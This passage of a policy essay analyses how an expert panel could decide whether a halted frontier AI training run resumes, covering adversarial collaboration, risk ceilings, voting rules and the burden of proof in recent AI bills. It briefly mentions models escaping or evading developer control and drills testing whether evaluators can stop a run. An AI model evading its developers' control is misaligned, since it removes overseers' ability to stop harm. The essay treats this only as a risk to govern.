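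No follow-up survey of the 22 participants seems to have been published, so nobody outside the project can tell whether they have updated as they said they would. The study gives some reason for doubt. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates when politicians began taking an interest. On a question about whether AI would cause two escalating disasters, the median concerned participant's estimate of existential catastrophe after a "yes" was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, so the same event raised their estimate in the first version and lowered it in the second. A panel should therefore ask its members for the reasoning behind each promised update, and give them more than ten minutes to answer.

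### Do opponents change their minds elsewhere?

Beliefs about AI might be unusually hard to change. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 collaborations, most of them in psychology and related fields. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory held under different conditions.

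No respondent said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not shifted position enough. These unflattering findings are fairly credible, because Tetlock also helped to run the AI study and has long advocated the method. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, serious conflict was rare, and most thought the result better than their usual work. These favourable findings need more caution, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. People whose collaborations collapsed might have answered very differently.

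The scholars recommended choosing opponents carefully, bringing in a neutral arbiter, and writing down agreements before starting. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. Others moved the two sides into separate email threads when tempers rose. The chair of a government panel usually does some of this, but a chair who also votes is a poor arbiter.

The method's most ambitious test so far concerns consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a brain network that includes the frontal areas broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. Leading supporters of each theory, including Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, co-authored *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace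 and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

According to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, the two camps devised the experiments with a neutral team, and independent laboratories collected the data. The camps and the neutral team agreed beforehand which results would count as a pass or a fail. The laboratories then recorded brain activity in 256 people using three techniques.

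*Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the outcome. Workspace theory predicted a burst of frontal activity when an image disappeared. The researchers did not find it, although the same areas had responded strongly when the image appeared. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, and they did not find that either. The neutral team declined to name a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

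The collaboration produced no winner, but two groups of eminent scientists did something rare by putting their names to a paper reporting that their own predictions had failed. Accepting the criteria in advance made those failures much harder to explain away. An AI panel could do the same by agreeing, before the outside evaluators' drill, how many minutes the evaluators may take to stop a run.

In another consciousness project, which compares three theories, the leader of each theory registers a prediction for every experiment and how confident they are in it. A failed prediction then counts for more if the leader was sure of it. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, warn that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to questions that are peripheral to all of them. The AI study had a similar difficulty,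 because a question that resolves by 2030 has to be about fairly early systems. Robinson and colleagues also advise against judging the theories until all the experiments are finished, but a panel that has to decide on an application may not be able to wait that long.

### Rival camps in AI since 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 study on the same scale, but some opponents have written together. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote a scenario of runaway AI progress within a few years joined Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually over decades. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should put today's kind of AI in charge of critical systems, and that governments need more capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. They still disagreed about how soon much stronger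 AI would arrive.

That statement suggests that people can agree on safeguards without agreeing on a probability. The nine panel members might all support the developer's offer of outside tests, even if some think the tests are not enough. A list of shared views is weaker than Kahneman's exercise, though, because it doesn't commit anyone to changing their mind if a particular thing happens. A map that outsiders draw, such as the sorting of podcast arguments by Koçak and colleagues, doesn't either.

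AI may also make collaborations easier to run. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help psychologists who disagreed about how strongly members of minorities stand out to observers.

### Tests that could change a vote

An adversarial collaboration can give the commissioner a list of tests and show whose views would change, in which direction and by how much. It cannot determine whether training should resume, and the study's measure of a crux doesn't quite fit that decision.

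The member at 5% said they would lower their estimate to 2.5% if the outside evaluators' drill succeeded. If this member gives the drill an 80% chance of success, a failure must raise their estimate to 15%. Suppose the member at 20% also gives it an 80% chance of success, and would move to 15% after a success and 40% after a failure. The drill is then worth 0.020 to the first member and 0.028 to the second by the formula above. But with a risk ceiling of 3%, the drill could change only the first member's vote, because the second would vote no after either result.

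A panel should therefore look for tests that could move a member's estimate across the ceiling, even if other tests would reveal more about the dispute. It can find them by asking each member what their estimate would be after each possible result. If no test that could be finished in time would change enough votes, the commissioner learns that waiting for more evidence will not help, and can save several months.

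### The science court

In *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz called for an institution that would rule on disputed facts. He recommended separating the scientific part of a public controversy from its political and moral parts, and separating the judges from the advocates. The idea became known as the science court.

In 1976, a US presidential task force under Kantrowitz worked out a procedure for judging disputed factual claims. Advocates for each side submit a list of factual claims, and those the other side accepts go into the record. The advocates argue about the rest and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges, who are accomplished scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. The judges publish their opinion on each disputed claim and leave the policy decision to elected officials.

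The procedure has advantages for the training run. Cross-examination could expose a safety claim that rests on a single test, and the list of uncontested facts would be useful even if the hearing never took place. The judges could rule on whether the evaluators can stop a run in time, or whether the developer's machines are secure against a well-funded thief.

Critics objected that facts and values don't separate neatly, because someone has to decide which facts the court will hear. This became a practical problem in Minnesota in the late 1970s, when the governor proposed a science court on the health effects of a high-voltage power line. Farmers who opposed the line also wanted a hearing on wider questions, such as whether the region needed it, and the court never met. Similarly, an AI developer would want the judges to consider only its own safeguards, while its opponents would want to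 discuss what rival companies will do once the halt ends.

Advocates are also under pressure to win, so a good one would never name the evidence that would prove their case wrong, as Kahneman's protocol asks people to do. A court's ruling may carry more authority than the evidence justifies. If judges had ruled on ozone loss in 1980, they might well have endorsed the models that failed to predict the ozone hole.

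Finding neutral judges would be harder in AI than it was for power lines. Anyone who knows enough to follow the arguments has probably already taken a position, and the 2023 participants gave little weight to authorities from the other side. Both camps might accept scientists from neighbouring fields. But if the commissioner asked these scientists whether the risk is above 3%, they would have to form their own estimates, and three judges who had heard the same advocates could still differ by orders of magnitude.

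## From a spread of estimates to a verdict

Even neutral judges would need two further decisions to turn nine estimates into a verdict. Someone has to set a risk ceiling, and someone has to choose the default, meaning what happens to the halt if the panel reaches no answer. Research on AI risk supplies neither the ceiling nor the default. For instance, Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line in their survey a "descriptive reference level" for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to their severity scale could move a risk across it.

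### Where a ceiling comes from

The simplest ceiling comes from comparing expected losses with benefits. Let p be the probability that resuming causes a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit of resuming. The expected loss is p × L, so resuming is worthwhile if

p × L < B, or p < B / L.

The ceiling is the ratio of benefit to loss. (If the benefit arrives only when there is no catastrophe, the ceiling is B / (B + L), which turns 3% into 2.9%.)

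Suppose the commissioner measures both in lives. A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people. If resuming now would save 8.3 million lives over the decade, for example through new medicines, the ceiling is 1%. If it would save 25 million, the ceiling is 3%. The panel's median estimate is 2%, so the commissioner should refuse in the first case and approve in the second. The verdict can therefore depend on how quickly people expect AI to cure diseases, even if nobody changes their estimate of the danger.

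The loss is at least as hard to estimate. The panel's definition covers every disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, including extinction. If one in five such catastrophes killed everybody and the rest killed exactly a tenth, the average loss would be 28% of humanity, and the ceiling of 3% would fall to about 1.1%. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born would set the ceiling far lower. Economic models can support a much higher one. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones found that a planner might accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very fast growth, but far less if extra income quickly loses its value as people get richer. Ceilings, like estimates of the risk, can therefore differ by orders of magnitude.

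The p in the formula is only the risk that resuming adds, so members have to subtract the risk they expect if the halt stays in force from the risk they expect if work resumes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below treat the risk under the halt as negligible unless they include a figure for it.

### Waiting for evidence

The panel can also put off its answer. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice cannot be undone, there is value in keeping the other available, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. A halt would keep the panel's options open because the panel could end it next year, whereas nobody can recall a model after thieves have copied it.

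One option is to wait six months for the outside evaluators' drill. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units and resuming is a gain of 3, the ceiling is 3%. Six months is a twentieth of the decade, so the delay reduces the gain to 2.85. The table shows the expected value of each option for three members. The member at 5% gave their figures earlier, and the other two members' figures are invented.

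| Member's estimate | Chance that the drill succeeds | Estimate after success / failure | Resume now | Refuse for good | Wait for the drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.05% / 5.05% | 2.90 | 0 | 2.77 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% / 11% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 5% | 80% | 2.5% / 15% | −2.00 | 0 | 0.28 |

For the member at 5%, resuming now is worth 3 − 5 = −2. If this member waits, there is an 80% chance of a success, after which resuming is worth 2.85 − 2.5 = 0.35. After a failure the member refuses and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28.

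The member at 2% would vote yes today but should also prefer to wait, because they would not want the run if the drill failed. Waiting is better for them until the delay removes about 30% of the benefit, which would take roughly three years. Only the member at 0.1% should want to start immediately. So a motion to wait for the drill could win votes from both sides of a panel that would otherwise split 5–4.

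Waiting can add to the risk it was meant to reduce if a rival outside the halt is catching up. A sceptic may also reasonably suspect that one test will lead to a demand for another. The panel can address this suspicion by naming the test and the date of the next vote when it decides to wait.

### Ceilings in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have put numbers on the risk they will tolerate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a guideline for large releases of radioactive material in its 1986 safety goals, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has a figure for failures that would destroy an airliner.

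| Harm | Ceiling | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One industrial accident kills 50 or more people (Britain) | 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.2% |
| A member of the public dies from a risk imposed on them (Britain) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% |
| A reactor releases a large amount of radioactive material (US) | 1 in 1 million a year | 0.001% |
| One type of failure destroys an airliner (US) | about 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 0.003% for an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year |

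Six of the nine panel members gave the run a higher chance of leading to more than 800 million deaths than the British limit allows for an accident that kills 50. The British limit for individuals, 0.1% over ten years, is easier to convert into a ceiling on p. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, each person's chance of dying in it is a tenth of p, so the ceiling is 1%. A commissioner could defend 1% as the most that an ordinary safety regulator would tolerate, but that would be generous, because the British figures are outer limits. Companies below them must still reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. Regulators also want large accidents to be rarer than small ones. If the limit for 50 deaths fell in proportion as the number killed rose, the ceiling for 830 million would be one in 83 billion a year.

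Nobody could show that a training run meets such a standard, because the panel's estimates depend on argument, whereas aircraft engineers can test components and count failures. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies use a numerical ceiling mainly to decide which dangerous abilities should make them stop, and then rely on tests for those abilities. There is also a reasonable argument for a higher ceiling in AI, since society can replace one power plant with another, but advanced AI may offer benefits that nothing else can. Anyone who relies on that argument should state the benefit they are assuming.

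US legislators have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of that bill, since revised, would have required large developers to write their own safety frameworks, including thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company applying to resume training would then have a large influence on the risk limit for its own training run.

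### Five rules for the same nine estimates

The commissioner still needs a rule for comparing the nine numbers with the ceiling. The first four rules in the table below are familiar by now. The last comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), which describes a person who considers several probabilities possible and has no basis for choosing between them. This person works out each action's expected result under every one of those probabilities, then picks the action whose worst expected result is least bad. This explains why many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, which might hold few balls of whichever colour they choose.

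| Resume if … | Ceiling 1% | Ceiling 3% | Ceiling 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mean (8.6%) is below the ceiling | No | No | Yes |
| the median (2%) is below it | No | Yes | Yes |
| at least six of the nine members are below it | No | No | Yes |
| every member is below it | No | No | No |
| the worst credible estimate (40%) is below it | No | No | No |

At a ceiling of 1%, all the rules give the same verdict, so the commissioner doesn't need to choose between them. At higher ceilings, the choice of rule affects who has the power to decide the verdict.

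If the panel uses the mean, a single worried member can often block the run by exaggerating. When the ceiling is below 11%, one member can block it by reporting 100%, even if the other eight report zero. With a 15% ceiling, the member whose estimate is 40% would have to report about 98%. Sceptics have no comparable power, because lowering an already low estimate barely changes the mean.

No member has a veto when the panel uses the median estimate. A member who accepts the ceiling gains nothing by misreporting their estimate, but one who thinks the ceiling is too high has a reason to overstate the risk. If the ceiling is 3%, the member whose estimate is 2% could change the verdict to no by reporting 3.1%.

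The two-thirds rule lets any four members block a run together, and members are as tempted to cheat as they are under the median. At a ceiling of 3%, the four members at 5% and above would block the run unless the first of them changed position after a successful drill.

If every member's estimate must be below the ceiling, each member has a veto, and those who want to resume can't overcome it by changing their own estimates.

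Acting on the worst credible estimate gives the most power to whoever decides which estimates are credible, even though it looks like the same rule. With a ceiling of 15%, the verdict is still no if the member at 40% is excluded, because the worst remaining estimate is 20%. Excluding the member at 20% as well lowers the worst estimate to 10% and changes the verdict to yes. A strategic member would report the highest number that whoever judges credibility will accept.

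Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also doesn't automatically favour the halt, because it applies to both actions. Suppose one member thinks an indefinite halt has a 45% chance of ending in catastrophe, because a secret military project would develop advanced AI first, without safeguards. The worst estimate for halting is then 45% and the worst for resuming is 40%, so the rule favours resuming. Panels that apply it only to the proposal in front of them are using a different, more one-sided rule.

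### Precaution and the lone pessimist

People can favour precaution without believing the member whose estimate is 40%, as long as they aren't certain that member is wrong. If the commissioner gives that estimate a 10% chance of being right, it adds four percentage points to the expected risk, enough to break a 3% ceiling even if every other view implies no risk. To stay under the ceiling, the commissioner would have to be at least 92.5% sure that the member is wrong, on a subject where nobody has a record of being right. Wrongly ending a halt is also worse than wrongly extending one, because the panel can reverse an extension at its next meeting, whereas ending the halt may already have exposed hundreds of millions of people to a danger they never agreed to.

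This is a strong argument for giving high estimates a lot of weight, which the mean already does, but letting the highest estimate decide by itself is much harder to defend. Adding a member can raise the highest estimate but never lower it, so a larger panel would approve fewer runs even if the new members were all better informed. If the appointing official had included Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%, the panel could hardly ever approve a run, whatever evidence had persuaded the other members.

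Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They mainly discuss the opposite case, in which any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with a project alone. The most optimistic of them then decides, and the group does too many harmful things. That is a good reason to have a halt, since without one the most optimistic developer decides for everybody. But they point out that the same arithmetic applies, with the sign reversed, when any one person can spoil a project.

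In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value is its true value plus a random error. If a run is worth approving by one standard deviation of that error, after accounting for the chance of catastrophe, a single member would wrongly block it 16% of the time. If any one of nine members could block it and their errors were independent, the panel would wrongly block it 79% of the time. The figure would be lower for members who have read the same file, because their errors would be correlated, but the panel would still be biased toward blocking.

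Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people with a veto should reason much like the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, by asking how likely they are to be right if everybody else wants to go ahead. The member at 40% might then lower their estimate. They might also reasonably reply that eight colleagues who trusted the same misleading safety tests don't provide eight separate reasons to change one's mind.

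The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that there are usually risks on every side, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids inaction too. A halt that delays a cure leads to deaths, even if nobody can name the victims. This objection is persuasive against precaution as a slogan, but less so against a commissioner who has included both the lives saved and the lives at risk in the ratio of B to L. It also doesn't show that the two are close to equal. For this panel, a two-thirds rule seems a fair compromise. It stops one pessimist from blocking the run, but blocks it if four of the nine members put the risk above a 3% ceiling.

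### Different estimates, same verdict

Experts whose estimates are far apart can still agree on a verdict if the ceiling is low enough, as all nine members would at 0.001%. Some real sceptics regard small risks as unacceptable. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration with 22 participants, the sceptical group ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, but one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A third described the risk as low at a glance but much too high given the stakes. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, even though they were much lower than the concerned group's.

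These comments aren't votes for a halt. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.12% and regards 1% as intolerable could consistently vote to resume, and a handful of remarks can't establish how much risk the whole group would accept. But if every member would refuse to resume at a 0.1% risk, two more weeks of arguing over whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% would be wasted. A chair should therefore ask all members for the highest risk they would accept before trying to narrow the range of estimates.

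### Same verdict, incompatible reasons

Agreement on a verdict can also be misleading. Economists usually assume that if everyone prefers one option, the group should choose it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued that this assumption is much less convincing when people reach the same preference through conflicting beliefs and conflicting values that happen to cancel out. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) gave the example of a duel. Both men agree to fight because each is confident of winning, but at least one must be wrong, so their agreement is a bad reason to let them fight.

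Something similar could happen with two panel members who both vote to resume.

| | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit of resuming | Loss from catastrophe | Ceiling | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member X | 10% | 20 | 100 | 20% | +10 |
| Member Y | 0.1% | 1 | 800 | 0.125% | +0.2 |
| Average of the two | 5.05% | 10.5 | 450 | 2.3% | −12.2 |

X thinks the run is dangerous but votes yes because X expects enormous benefits. Y expects little benefit and, because Y counts future generations, considers a catastrophe far worse than X does. Y still votes yes because Y thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible. Y would vote no if Y accepted X's probability of catastrophe, and X would vote no if X accepted Y's view of the benefits and losses. A commissioner who gave equal weight to both members' beliefs and values would refuse the run, even though the panel voted unanimously for it.

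Averaging the benefits and losses assumes that X and Y measure them on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Even so, the example is a reason not to treat a 9–0 vote as final. The chair can test the vote by asking members whether they would vote the same way if a colleague's probability turned out to be right. A verdict that passes this test is safer to act on than one that depends on two errors favoring the same verdict.

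### Who has to prove what

When the evidence cannot settle whether the risk is under the ceiling, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the ceiling is 3%, with five estimates below it and four above. If the developer must show that the run is safe enough, five estimates out of nine are weak support, and the halt continues. If the government must show that the run is too dangerous, its four estimates are even weaker support, and training resumes. Proposals for governing AI differ widely on who should have the burden.

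| Proposal | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | The prohibition stays |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | The developer may not release the model without approval |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | The developer may release the model once a deadline passes |
| Draft bill circulated by Anthropic (October 2026) | The developer may release the model unless a court blocks it |

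The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised, puts the heaviest burden on developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. An expert panel could help establish scientific consensus but can't supply public buy-in. The Statement doesn't define "broad". A successful drill might be enough if the word means that six of nine experts accept the risk, but the prohibition could last for decades if it means the kind of agreement that climate scientists reached about human influence on the climate. The Statement does at least allow the prohibition to be lifted. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a bill introduced that September that would make the ban permanent, whatever a panel concluded.

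Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the testing. This is close to how regulators treat medicines. But approval before release comes late for the catastrophic risks the panel is judging, because a model can escape or be stolen as soon as it exists. A rival proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would intervene earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

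A rule can also appear to put the burden on developers while still letting them proceed by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The rule's strictness would depend on how many evaluators the government employed. A panel with the same kind of deadline would approve a training run by default if it didn't finish its report on time.

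The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress places the burden on the government. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would far exceed the threshold for harm, but a 20% chance of disaster at some point in the next ten years might not count as "imminent". The government could therefore lose even if all nine panel members testified to that risk.

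The Commerce Department would also have to make its case to a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would already have heard about that danger in the government's petition, so the omission may matter less than Calvin fears, but the instructions still mention only one side of the comparison between p × L and B.

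Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the basic design in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but conceded that the bar mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. The company had taken the harm threshold from California law and modelled the court procedure on emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary harms, while some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. That is the better order for irreversible harms, provided the court hears the case within days. Cimino's worry about abuse is also legitimate, and Mowshowitz agrees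 that officials forced Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline in a damaging, improvised way.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Its firmest promise was about the wording that would override state laws. Cimino made no commitment on the burden of proof beyond continuing to talk.

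Wrongly halting the training run would do less harm than wrongly allowing it, which is a reason to keep the halt as the default. Each six months of unnecessary delay would lose about a twentieth of the benefit, by the figures used earlier. Under a two-thirds rule, however, a default with no end date would let the same four members prolong the halt indefinitely. The commissioner can limit this by fixing the date of the next vote in advance and requiring anyone who votes no to name a result that would change their vote. If a member says no result would, the commissioner should decide before the next vote whether to reappoint them.
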